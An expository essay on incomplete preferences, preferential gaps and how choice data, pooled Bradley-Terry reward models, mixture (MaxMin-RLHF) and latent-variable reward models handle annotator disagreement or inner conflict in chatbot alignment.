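*Partial representations of orderings* (2024) cites a result by Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every preorder, complete or not, has a multi-utility representation, meaning that a set of functions can represent it. A preorder is a relation in which every option is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).

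To prove this, define for each option z a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, so no function scores x below y. Conversely, suppose no function scores x below y. The function for y gives y a 1, so it must also give x a 1, which means x is at least as good as y.

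For the three responses, this recipe produces three functions. The function for A gives 1 to A and A+, the function for B gives 1 only to B, and the function for A+ gives 1 only to A+. Together they rank A+ above A and leave B unranked against both, as the two weights do. None of the three functions represents honesty, kindness or a person. Finding a set of functions that fits someone's preferences is therefore no evidence that she has that many values or selves.

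No set of functions can represent circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because any relation that a set represents in this way must be transitive.

Preferences over lotteries need stronger assumptions. Dubra and colleagues assume the Independence axiom, a continuity axiom that rules out sudden jumps, and a suitably bounded space of outcomes. Under these assumptions, there is a set of scoring functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected score is at least as high under every function in the set. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker continuity axiom is enough if the space of options has finite or countably infinite dimension, but not in general if the dimension is uncountable. This limit hardly matters for a finite list of chatbot responses. Independence is the more serious restriction, since some theories of incomplete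 preferences drop it.

Dubra and colleagues also prove that preferences over lotteries determine only the largest set that fits them, and many smaller sets fit equally well. Adding 0.5, or any other weight between the torn annotator's 0.4 and 0.6, doesn't change which preferences the set represents, because whenever the two outer weights rank a pair of options the same way, every weight between them does too. Multiplying all the scores under one weight by ten doesn't change them either. Even with a complete record of her preferences, we could not tell whether she wavers between two weightings or takes the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 seriously.

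### Permissible orderings and the jury in one head

A multi-utility representation describes the preferences a person has. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, use a similar structure for the preferences she could fittingly have. They start from the criteria that matter to a comparison and suppose that several ways of weighing them are admissible. Each admissible weighting produces a permissible ordering of the options. A is better than B if every permissible ordering puts A higher, and the two are equally good if every one ranks them equally. If the orderings disagree, A and B are unranked. (Hájek and Rabinowicz's own word for such options is "incommensurable".)

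On this account, an annotator could settle on a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 without making a mistake, and the torn annotator has not settled on either.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that options can be more or less close to being ranked. Many people could not say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. They may find it a little easier to favor Einstein over Chopin, easier again over Schumann, and easy over Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz call A "almost better" than B if nearly all permissible orderings put A above B. This explains the familiar hesitation of a person who leans one way but can see how somebody sensible might lean the other.

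Almost-betterness behaves strangely in a sequence. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. If two-thirds counts as "almost all", each option is almost better than the one before it. Yet every ordering puts 1 above 4, so a person who accepted each almost-improvement would end up with something worse than she started with. Longer sequences can produce the same result with majorities arbitrarily close to unanimity.

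Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that this is a strengthened version of Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle although no voter's own preferences do. They offer the model for conflict within a person as well as between people, writing that an ambivalent person may be like "a group of somewhat conflicting 'jurors'". They also acknowledge that defenders of the vagueness view could use the same structure.

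In a real group, the jurors' voting power comes from counting people, so 60 out of 100 have 60% of it, but within one person there is nothing to count. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some orderings more weight because those orderings balance the criteria more reasonably, and they say they infer these weights from value judgments they already accept. So "60% of her" summarizes her judgments and can't serve as independent evidence for them.

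Their account was meant to solve a puzzle in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that it can do so only with serious drawbacks, though they still regard degrees as an improvement on a single category of unranked options. The comparison with a jury doesn't depend on solving that puzzle.

### The same numbers as two people

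Now suppose the two columns of weights belong to two people. Nora gives honesty 0.4 and Omar gives it 0.6. The table stays the same. Both think A+ is better than A, but they disagree about whether either is better than B. The rule that every function must agree is now the Pareto criterion from economics, which counts a change as an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

The mathematical literature uses both readings, sometimes in the same paper. Dubra and colleagues motivate incomplete preferences first by one person's indecision and then by decision makers that consist of several agents, such as a coalition. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions both a person unsure of her future tastes and a decision maker "composed of several agents". *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) requires agreement between an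 optimistic and a pessimistic assessment by the same decision maker.

The gap means something different here than it does for the torn annotator. Nora and Omar each have a clear preference between A and B, but as a pair they have none. If we asked Nora to apply the small-improvement test to A and B, she would say that B is better both before and after the improvement.

The averaged score also affects the two cases differently. A chatbot that always chooses A+ over B gives the torn annotator something she finds acceptable. It gives Nora 4.6 every time when she could have had 5.6, while Omar always gets his way, so she can reasonably ask for a justification.

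Some changes that don't affect the torn annotator's preferences can still change a group's result. Suppose a third person, Priya, joins with a weight of 0.5. Unanimous judgments stay the same, for the reason given above, but a vote between A+ and B goes from a tie to a two-to-one win for A+. Multiplying Nora's scores by ten also preserves the unanimous judgments, but the sum of her scores and Omar's, which had been 10 for both A and B, becomes 49.6 for A and 60.4 for B. Anyone adding their scores must first decide how Nora's units compare with Omar's, and their preferences don't determine that.

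### One person's criteria as voters

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is usually read as a result about groups. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can meet four conditions at once. The overall ranking must be complete and transitive, whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone ranks X above Y, the overall ranking must do so too. How it ranks X and Y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, no individual can be a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail.

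The proof of Arrow's theorem doesn't require the rankings to come from different people. Morreau (2014), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, traces the theorem's application to a single person's criteria back to Kenneth May in 1954 and Susan Hurley in 1985. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause named their 1986 chapter on the subject after Goethe's Faust, who laments that two souls live in his breast. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, explains that if an agent ranks outcomes along several incommensurable dimensions, the theorem implies that in general she has no single overall ranking.

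The three-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* can be adapted to one person with three criteria. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs X, Y and Z. She ranks them X, Y, Z for interest; Y, Z, X for pay; and Z, X, Y for free time. If she lets the majority of her criteria decide, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so her choice depends on which pair she compares first. If she compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, she takes Z. If she starts with Y and Z, she takes X. Vienneau rejects pairwise voting within a person for this reason, and reports that Krause uses the word "character" for the method an agent uses to choose given her different rankings, which means that two people with identical criteria could differ in character.

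Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, asks when someone can form one consistent preference from several identities, each of which may leave some options unranked. With such gaps, cycles can appear with only two identities and four options. Suppose a man ranks W above X and Y above Z as a parent, and X above Y and Z above W as a doctor, with no view in either role about the other pairs. If he follows whichever identity has a view, he prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W.

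One way out is to drop the demand for a complete overall ranking. A rule that ranks one option above another only when every criterion agrees satisfies Arrow's other conditions and never produces a cycle, but it can leave options unranked. The job-seeker's criteria don't all agree on any pair of jobs, so all three jobs are unranked. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, thinks it was a mistake to demand a complete ranking. Arrow assumed that a rational society settles its value conflicts before choosing, and Levi observes that standard theories assume the same of individuals. He argues that if we doubt a person has to resolve every conflict before she can choose rationally, we can seriously doubt it for groups too.

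Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. The scores for A and B do this because they measure how much honesty and kindness each response has, and each weight sets how the two trade off. Any fixed weight gives a complete overall ranking, so the only remaining conflict is over which weight to choose. Whether such information exists is disputed. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a debate about how scientists choose between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Samir Okasha proposed avoiding Arrow's result by measuring support for theories in numbers that can be compared across criteria. Jacob Stegenga replied that in most cases of interest, scientists have only rankings that they cannot compare. An annotator asked to score a response 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness might also object that they can only rank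 responses on each value and cannot compare the two rankings.

### Claims that people have and criteria lack

Arrow's conditions look less compelling when the voters are criteria. The ban on dictators, for example, prevents the unfairness of letting one person override another in every conflict. Someone who always lets honesty override kindness may be rigid, but she wrongs no one by ignoring a criterion. Philosophers and engineers do disagree about whether one criterion should ever dominate, but they are disputing whether the resulting choices would be good, not whether they are fair. Gaertner reports that Marcel Weber would allow a dominant criterion for theory choice, while Okasha and some writers on engineering design reject it.

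The same is true of equal treatment. Maarten Franssen, whose work Gaertner also discusses, holds that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing for several people, except that voters normally count equally and criteria rarely do. Gaertner suggests that this is easy to fix by counting an important criterion more than once or adding a closely related one. This works mathematically, but among people it amounts to giving one person a second vote or adding a voter with similar preferences.

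These differences come from the separateness of persons. Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the kind of reasoning that suits one person. A person can sensibly accept a painful afternoon at the dentist because she will enjoy the later comfort herself. Sen and Williams make the related point that in a theory of personal morality we can assume a single agent who works out what is right without begging a large question, but for public policy that assumption needs a defense.

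So Nora may have a claim to a turn. If the chatbot has been blunt with both of them all week, fairness might call for some comfort on Saturday, or for Omar to give way on something else. But if the torn annotator chooses bluntly all week, she has no one to compensate, though she may regret the kindness she left out.

A person can also revise her weights. Suppose the annotator remembers how angry she was when a doctor kept bad news from her, and concludes that honesty deserves a weight of at least 0.55. At 0.55, A scores 5.3 and B scores 4.7, and A's lead is larger at 0.6, so the gap has closed because she has made up her mind. Deleting Nora from the data would change the set in exactly the same way, but it would ignore someone who still disagrees. It is up to Nora whether to change her view, perhaps after talking to Omar.

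A person's later self may have some complaint against her earlier self when a choice is irreversible and her values later change. But unlike in the case of Nora and Omar, the person who complains is also the one who made the choice and had whatever benefit it brought.

Levi wants the same theory of rational choice to cover persons and institutions, but he accepts that they differ in morally relevant ways. He says that treating a company as an agent does not mean granting it the moral concern we owe a human being. Modeling a person as a group calls for similar caution. A developer who models one conflicted annotator as a small population represents the gap in her preferences correctly, but may then balance her weightings as though each deserved a fair share, including those she would abandon on reflection. If the developer instead models a population as one conflicted person, they may pick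 any option that seems acceptable and overlook that the same people lose every time.

### Does pluralism rule out a complete representation?

*The Specification Trap* claims that no consistent utility function can completely represent plural values. This is correct if people have preferential gaps, but incommensurable values alone do not guarantee gaps. In its introduction, the essay makes the stronger claim that "no consistent formal object" can represent human values completely.

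If a person's preferences are transitive, a set of functions can represent every preference, every indifference and every gap in her ranking, so the broader claim is false as a statement about preferences. Like any ranking, the set still omits her reasons and what she might regret.

The essay later concedes that a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective, can hold several incommensurable objectives at once. It could have conceded more, because a set of permissible weightings draws distinctions that a frontier doesn't. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both lie on a frontier, although the choice between them is easy. Weightings can identify such easy choices. Suppose the only alternative to A is an evasive, curt response that scores 1 for honesty and 2.1 for kindness. Both are on the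 frontier, because A is more honest and the curt response is slightly kinder. With honesty weighted at 0.4 or 0.6, the curt response scores 1.66 or 1.44, against 4.4 or 5.6 for A, so A is better under both weightings. A set of weightings can also distinguish a gap from indifference, which the same essay complains a frontier can't do, because indifference requires equal scores under all the weightings.

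*The Specification Trap* then turns from representation to action. It argues that a system must eventually act, so it has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily and give up its claim to be aligned, or ask a human every time, which is impractical on a large scale. Choosing arbitrarily is less damaging than the essay suggests, at least for one person. If she regards both responses as acceptable, an arbitrary choice between them contradicts none of her preferences. Systems with a single utility function also have to choose arbitrarily when scores tie. The objection is stronger for a group, where an arbitrary choice may favor the same people repeatedly, and for a long series of choices, which can leave even one person worse off.

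Asking a human also becomes more practical if the system records which options the person cannot compare, since it can limit its questions to those. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a model in which a robot learns what a person wants from her choices and decides whether to act or defer to her. They prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences, because she may choose differently the next time. In models of this kind, a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it treats her as irrational and is too sure of what she wants. A robot that records the options as incomparable does not mistake her varying choices for irrationality.

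Only the essay's objection to specifications that stop changing still holds. A set of weightings can be as out of date as a single score. If the annotator decides that honesty deserves a weight of at least 0.55 but the stored weights remain 0.4 and 0.6, the system will still treat A and B as unranked after she has made up her mind.

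## Proofs about what choice data reveal about the source of disagreement

A set of weightings can represent the torn annotator's preferences, but a developer would first have to learn the weightings from her choices. Saravanan and colleagues prove how much different kinds of choice data can reveal about why annotators disagree. They don't assume the Bradley-Terry formula or any other link between scores and choices, so developers cannot overcome the limits they prove by training a better reward model on the same data.

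### Three quantities for each question

A question consists of a prompt and two responses, A and B. The model codes an annotator's answer as +1 if she strictly prefers A, −1 if she strictly prefers B, and 0 if she has no strict preference, which could mean a tie, a preferential gap or a refusal to judge. It also gives each annotator a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects her answers, such as her values or how she reads the instructions.

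Her type determines two numbers. One, *a*, is the chance that she has no strict preference. The other, *m*, is her chance of preferring A minus her chance of preferring B. If she would prefer A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and neither 20% of the time, then *a* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues then define three quantities for the whole population:

- μ, the average direction of preference, is the mean of *m*. It runs from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to 1 (everyone always prefers A).
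- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m* between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same *m*, and 1 if half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B.
- α is the mean of *a*, the share of responses that are not a strict preference.

A mixed record of choices doesn't imply a high τ. If a thousand annotators each choose A or B with equal probability, their choices split about evenly, but τ is 0 because every annotator has the same choice probabilities.

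### What anonymous forced choices leave open

When the form has only two buttons, the model assumes that an annotator with no strict preference tosses a fair coin. She therefore chooses A with probability (1 + *m*)/2, and averaging over everyone gives

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ)/2.

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so an anonymous record of forced choices can reveal only μ. The theorem also gives the exact range of what remains possible. For a given μ, values of τ and α fit the record if and only if

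0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits exist because someone who often has no preference cannot also lean strongly one way, so *m* is never larger in size than 1 − *a*. Unless the record is unanimous, a range of values remains. Suppose annotators choose A 70% of the time, which makes μ 0.4. All of these populations would produce that record:

- Everyone chooses A 70% of the time, at random (τ = 0, α = 0).
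- 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B (τ = 0.84, α = 0).
- 40% of people always prefer A and 60% have no strict preference (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6).

Such populations produce identical records, so any test for telling two of them apart must have an error rate of at least 50% for one of them, even with more annotators.

The 50-50 record from the patient's case has μ = 0 and is consistent with three extreme explanations, which Saravanan and colleagues treat as separate worlds. In the noisy world, everyone's preference varies at random from moment to moment. In the split world, half the annotators always prefer the blunt response and half always prefer the comforting one, as in the divided group. In the no-preference world, nobody strictly prefers either response but everyone has to pick one, like the torn annotator.

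| | Noisy world | Split world | No-preference world |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ and α | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Each person chooses once | 50-50 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| Each person chooses twice | Half change their answer | Nobody changes | Half change their answer |
| "Neither" is allowed | 50-50, no "neither" | 50-50, no "neither" | All "neither" |

The fair-coin assumption is generous, because torn people may not choose each response equally often. Suppose everyone is torn, but people choose the blunt response 70% of the time because it is shorter. The recorded choices then split 70-30, exactly as they would if μ were 0.4 and torn people chose by a fair coin, although nobody prefers the blunt response. If developers don't know how people choose when they have no preference, they cannot recover even μ from forced choices.

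### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

As the table shows, asking each person the same question twice isolates the split world. It also provides a way to measure τ in less extreme cases. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The product of two choices is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

P(choices differ) = (1 − average product)/2.

If the choices come from two different people, they are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². If they come from the same person, the expected product for her is *m*². Averaged over everyone, that is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore:

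- Disagreement between people = (1 − μ²)/2
- Disagreement within people = (1 − μ² − τ)/2
- The difference between them = τ/2

In the 70-30 case where 40% of people always prefer A and the rest have no preference, two different people disagree 42% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 30% of the time. Doubling the 12-percentage-point difference gives τ = 0.24, as expected. But the figures would be the same if the other 60% had momentary preferences that varied at random, so repeating the question cannot reveal α.

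This method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her type. If the torn annotator remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, she will look like a member of the split world. Torn people will also look that way if they break ties by habit, with some always picking the blunt response and others always the comforting one. A long wait between the two questions would reduce the effect of memory but give people more time to change their minds.

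The share of people who press a "neither" button measures α directly, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B gives μ. The button distinguishes the no-preference world from the other two, but it can't distinguish the noisy world from the split one, since both produce an even division between A and B and no "neither" answers. Distinguishing all three worlds requires both repeated questions and a "neither" button.

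Asking people the same question twice with the "neither" button available would also show a developer whether some people find the question hard every time or everyone finds it hard sometimes. Suppose half of all answers are "neither". If half the people always answer that way, 50% will do so both times. If everyone answers "neither" half the time, independently on each occasion, only 25% will do so both times.

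Collecting these answers helps little if the training method cannot use them. *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard formula for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model, cannot handle ties.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data for 360 questions in three equal groups. In the first group, τ and α were both 0.02, and the right response was to average away the noise. In the second, τ was 0.35, and the right response was to personalize. In the third, α was 0.35, and the right response was to ask more or abstain. The groups had the same values of μ, so forced choices could not distinguish them. Each question had 512 anonymous choices, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated choices, and the same number of answers with "neither" allowed.

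A rule that used only anonymous choices did about as well as chance. Adding repeated choices identified the cases that called for personalization but not those that called for asking more, and adding the "neither" button did the reverse. Only using both reliably recovered all three groups. The simulation generated its data from the theorem's assumptions, used no human answers and fitted no reward model, so its results show how the estimates behave when those assumptions hold but not whether real annotators meet them.

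Estimating τ for a single question also takes a lot of data. Even with 64 repeated pairs, the standard error is about 0.12, nearly as large as the gap between 0.02 and the simulation's cutoff of 0.15. Many real datasets have one label per comparison, so developers would have to pool similar questions or collect repeats for a small sample.

### Recovering hidden types of annotator

A developer who knew that τ was high would know that people differ persistently, but not what they differ about. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask when annotators' choices can reveal their hidden types. In their model, each annotator scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between types. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into choice probabilities.

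Suppose half the annotators give frankness a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. For any pair of responses, the two halves' probabilities of choosing the first add up to 1, so the choices split 50-50 overall. The split would be the same if the annotators were divided over length instead, or if nobody cared about any feature. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, even data from infinitely many annotators can't identify which population produced it.

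Offering three responses can solve this problem. Suppose three responses score −1, 0 and 1 for frankness. Annotators who give frankness a weight of 2 mostly choose the frankest response, and those who give it −2 mostly choose the least frank. Each group chooses the middle response only about 12% of the time. If nobody cared about frankness, each response would get a third of the choices. We can therefore tell from the middle response's share that the population is divided, which we couldn't tell from any two-way comparison.

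The economist Jeremy Fox and others proved the general theorem in 2012. One choice per person from at least three options is enough to identify the distribution of weights, given infinitely many people, if the features vary enough, extreme weights are rare enough, and people's weights are independent of the responses they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain how ordinary data collection can violate this independence. If users write their own prompts, medical experts may ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. A developer could then mistake a difference between experts and other users for a difference between topics.

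MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a related proof that two-way comparisons alone give no information about correlations, while rankings of three alternatives by many people can. But under some models, three options are not enough. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, assign probabilities directly to whole preference orderings instead of describing options by their features. In that setting, choices from varying sets of options only narrow down the possible distributions over orderings. The three-option result thus depends largely on the assumption that scores are weighted sums of known features.

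Another solution is to ask each person to choose between responses in many different pairs. If a developer knew the person's chance of choosing each response in enough varied pairs, the developer could solve for that person's weights. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many.

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested three-way choices on simulated annotators of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice, and a program sorted the annotators into groups while training a language model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the best model in the set predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on two-way choices, and with 58.4% accuracy for both after training on three-way choices. Accuracy for the remaining personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%.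 Models trained on much more data with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%. Three-way choices helped where the theorem predicts, but most of the information about types was still missing in practice.

Even when the types are fully identified, they may not correspond to different people. When each annotator makes one choice, a population split between honesty and kindness produces the same data as one in which every person favors honesty on some days and kindness on others. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, studies inconsistent choices that may come from "either a single decision-maker, or a population of agents", and gives conditions under which an analyst can recover how many preferences lie behind them. A count of two could mean two groups of people or one person with two ways of weighing her values, and only records that link several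 choices to the same person can distinguish the two.

Choice records can also hide how strongly people feel, which matters for fairness between them. Suppose three-quarters of annotators mildly favor the blunt response and choose it 65% of the time, while the rest strongly favor the comforting one and choose it 95% of the time. Overall, each response is chosen half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the comforting response's average score is higher by about 0.27. If everyone were indifferent, the record would be the same, but the average scores would be equal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the average reward across users cannot be learned from anonymous preferences. A developer who wants to maximize that average therefore needs more than an anonymous record of which response won each comparison, even if different people's scores share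 a scale.

### How inner conflict can pass for something else

None of Saravanan and colleagues' three quantities measures inner conflict. With only two buttons, a torn annotator looks noisy. With a "neither" button, she may press it and add to α. But she may instead feel drawn to honesty one day and kindness the next, and report a sincere preference each time. Her *a* and *m* are then both 0, so by definition she belongs to the noisy world, along with people who click carelessly. A developer who followed the simulation's rule would treat her answers as noise and average them away, even after collecting both repeated choices and "neither" answers.

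A high τ is also ambiguous, because it may come from lasting differences in values or from annotators reading the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that persistent disagreement should always be preserved.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang argues against treating choices as evidence of values because of a similar ambiguity. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have been unable to rank the two and picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. Repeated questions and a "neither" button could help separate a settled preference from an arbitrary pick. They would not show whether someone with a settled preference once found the choice hard, unless she was asked before she made up her mind. If she makes up her mind between repetitions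 of the question, this also violates the assumption that her type is stable.

A "neither" answer can reflect a gap, a tie or a refusal, and α combines all three. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single "neither" button reveals only their total. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would reveal the share of each, provided that annotators use them correctly. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could, since the distinction takes careful conceptual work. This doubt is not based on tests of respondents, so how well they would do with clear instructions and examples is an open question. Relying on a few trained experts instead would make the data less representative of the public.

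The company could use the small-improvement test to look for gaps without asking annotators to name them. After an annotator answers "neither" to A and B, it could show her A+, a slightly better version of A, and ask her to compare it with each original response.

| Why she answered "neither" to A and B | A+ or A? | A+ or B? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks they are equally good | A+ | A+ |
| She has a preferential gap | A+ | Usually "neither" |
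| She refuses to judge | Neither | Neither |
| She cannot see the improvement | Neither | Neither |

The comparison with A shows that she noticed the improvement and cares about it. The test can still miss gaps. Under the torn annotator's two weightings, the blunt response ranked above B only if its honesty score was above 11. If A scores 10.8 for honesty and A+ scores 11.3, she will choose A+ over B, although she had a gap between A and B. She may also answer "neither" to A+ and B only because she is uncertain, as with Sartre's student.

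The company would learn much less by adding these questions to an anonymous two-button form. A torn annotator who tosses a coin splits evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, and always chooses A+ over A. The divided group produces the same three results, because those who put honesty first choose both A and A+ over B, while the others choose B over both. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to let annotators answer "neither" and keep each person's answers together.

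## Experiments with mixture and latent-variable reward models

Most developers pool their annotators' choices and train one reward model on all of them. Even when annotators disagree, the model learns a single ranking of the responses. Since 2023, researchers have used an old result about voting to work out which ranking it learns, and have built reward models designed to preserve the disagreement instead.

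### What pooling does to disagreement

Pooling preferences works like an election under the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over the responses it could face. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on mixed data ranks responses by this score, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response its own number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to Zermelo, whose result Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

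The table adapts an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues to the patient's case. A hundred annotators compare a blunt response, a frank but gentle one and an evasive one. The first three rows show how much they value each response.

| | Blunt | Gentle | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60 annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 30 annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 10 annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
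| Average worth | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of votes won | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.17 − 0.14 = 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

The blunt response beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40 and has the highest average worth, but Bradley-Terry training ranks the gentle response first. The gentle response gets 40% of the votes against the blunt one and 90% against the evasive one, an average of 65%, while the blunt response averages 60%.

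This happens because training stops when each response's predicted share of votes is right on average. With only two responses, this means the predicted split matches the recorded one, but with these three, no set of scores can match all three splits. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted share, so the response with the higher recorded average must end up with the higher score. The trained model predicts that 54% of annotators would choose the gentle response over the blunt one, although only 40% did.

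The blunt response would have come first if the company had never generated the evasive one. Pooling therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters especially for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, because these can change the scores of the other answers.

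The result also depends on how the company records votes. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. It ranks responses by how many majority votes they win against other responses, so the blunt response would come first with two wins.

Borda favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones with strong but narrow support. That may be reasonable for a divided group, though critics say it rewards bland responses. It also gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. A pooled reward model would score that information low, even though some students depend on it.

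Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, her mood or the value she is judging by. One annotator could produce exactly the same scores as a hundred if she weighed her values one way on 60 occasions, a second way on 30 and a third way on 10.

However, people with different preferences can game the rule by misreporting them. The 60 annotators who like the blunt response best could pretend to prefer the evasive response to the gentle one. The gentle response's average would then fall to 35%, the evasive one's would rise to 55%, and the blunt response would win with 60%. This problem doesn't arise when one annotator is torn between honesty and kindness, because those values don't cast votes.

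### Sorting annotators into groups

A mixture reward model assumes a few groups of annotators, each with its own reward function. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fitted one by expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting each group's model:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
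2. For each annotator, calculate how probable her recorded choices are under each model, and assign her to the model that makes them most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The method needs several choices from each annotator and a record of who made them. Once it has a reward model for each group, it trains a single chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. The objective is to maximize

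min over groups u of F_u(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the chatbot's behavior, and F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives the chatbot's responses. The last term is the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier behavior π₀. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated all their annotators. One small experiment used film reviews and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A majority group, which supplied 80% of the data, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and a minority group preferred the shorter text. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were positive and short.

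In a larger experiment with the model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between the groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

A single reward model trained on pooled data from two groups predicted the smaller group's choices poorly when the groups were very unequal in size. With equal groups, it predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

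GPT-4 then compared each finished chatbot with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The max-min chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one pooled reward won 55.1% and 45.1%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the max-min method, which had learned its groups from an even mix. A chatbot trained on a pooled reward from an even mix won 56% and 52%. Fifty prompts are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences.

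Applying the worst-off rule also requires information that choices do not provide. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions about choices, but it could change which group counts as the worst off.

In the film-review experiment, the "groups" are two criteria, positivity and brevity, which one reader could hold at once. Applying the worst-off rule to one person's values can select the response she likes least. The blunt response A scored 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and the comforting response B scored 2 and 8. Suppose a vague response, C, scores 4 for each. If honesty and kindness were two groups, the rule would pick C, because its lowest score is 4 while the lowest score of A and B is 2. But the torn annotator gives honesty a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, so she values C at 4 either way and A and B at 4.4 or more, which makes C her last choice. C might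 still be a fair choice for a population in which half the people care only about honesty and half only about kindness.

### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

In a latent-variable reward model, a response's score depends on an unobserved variable z, which researchers usually interpret as the annotator's type. Because z can vary continuously, types do not have to fall into a few fixed groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) inferred z from a few of a person's choices.

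Their method has two parts. An encoder, which is a neural network that compresses its input, takes several choices by one person and outputs q, a bell-shaped distribution over likely values of z. The reward model then scores each response using a value of z drawn from q, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into choice probabilities. Training adjusts both parts together to maximize

the average of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)), minus KL(q ‖ p).

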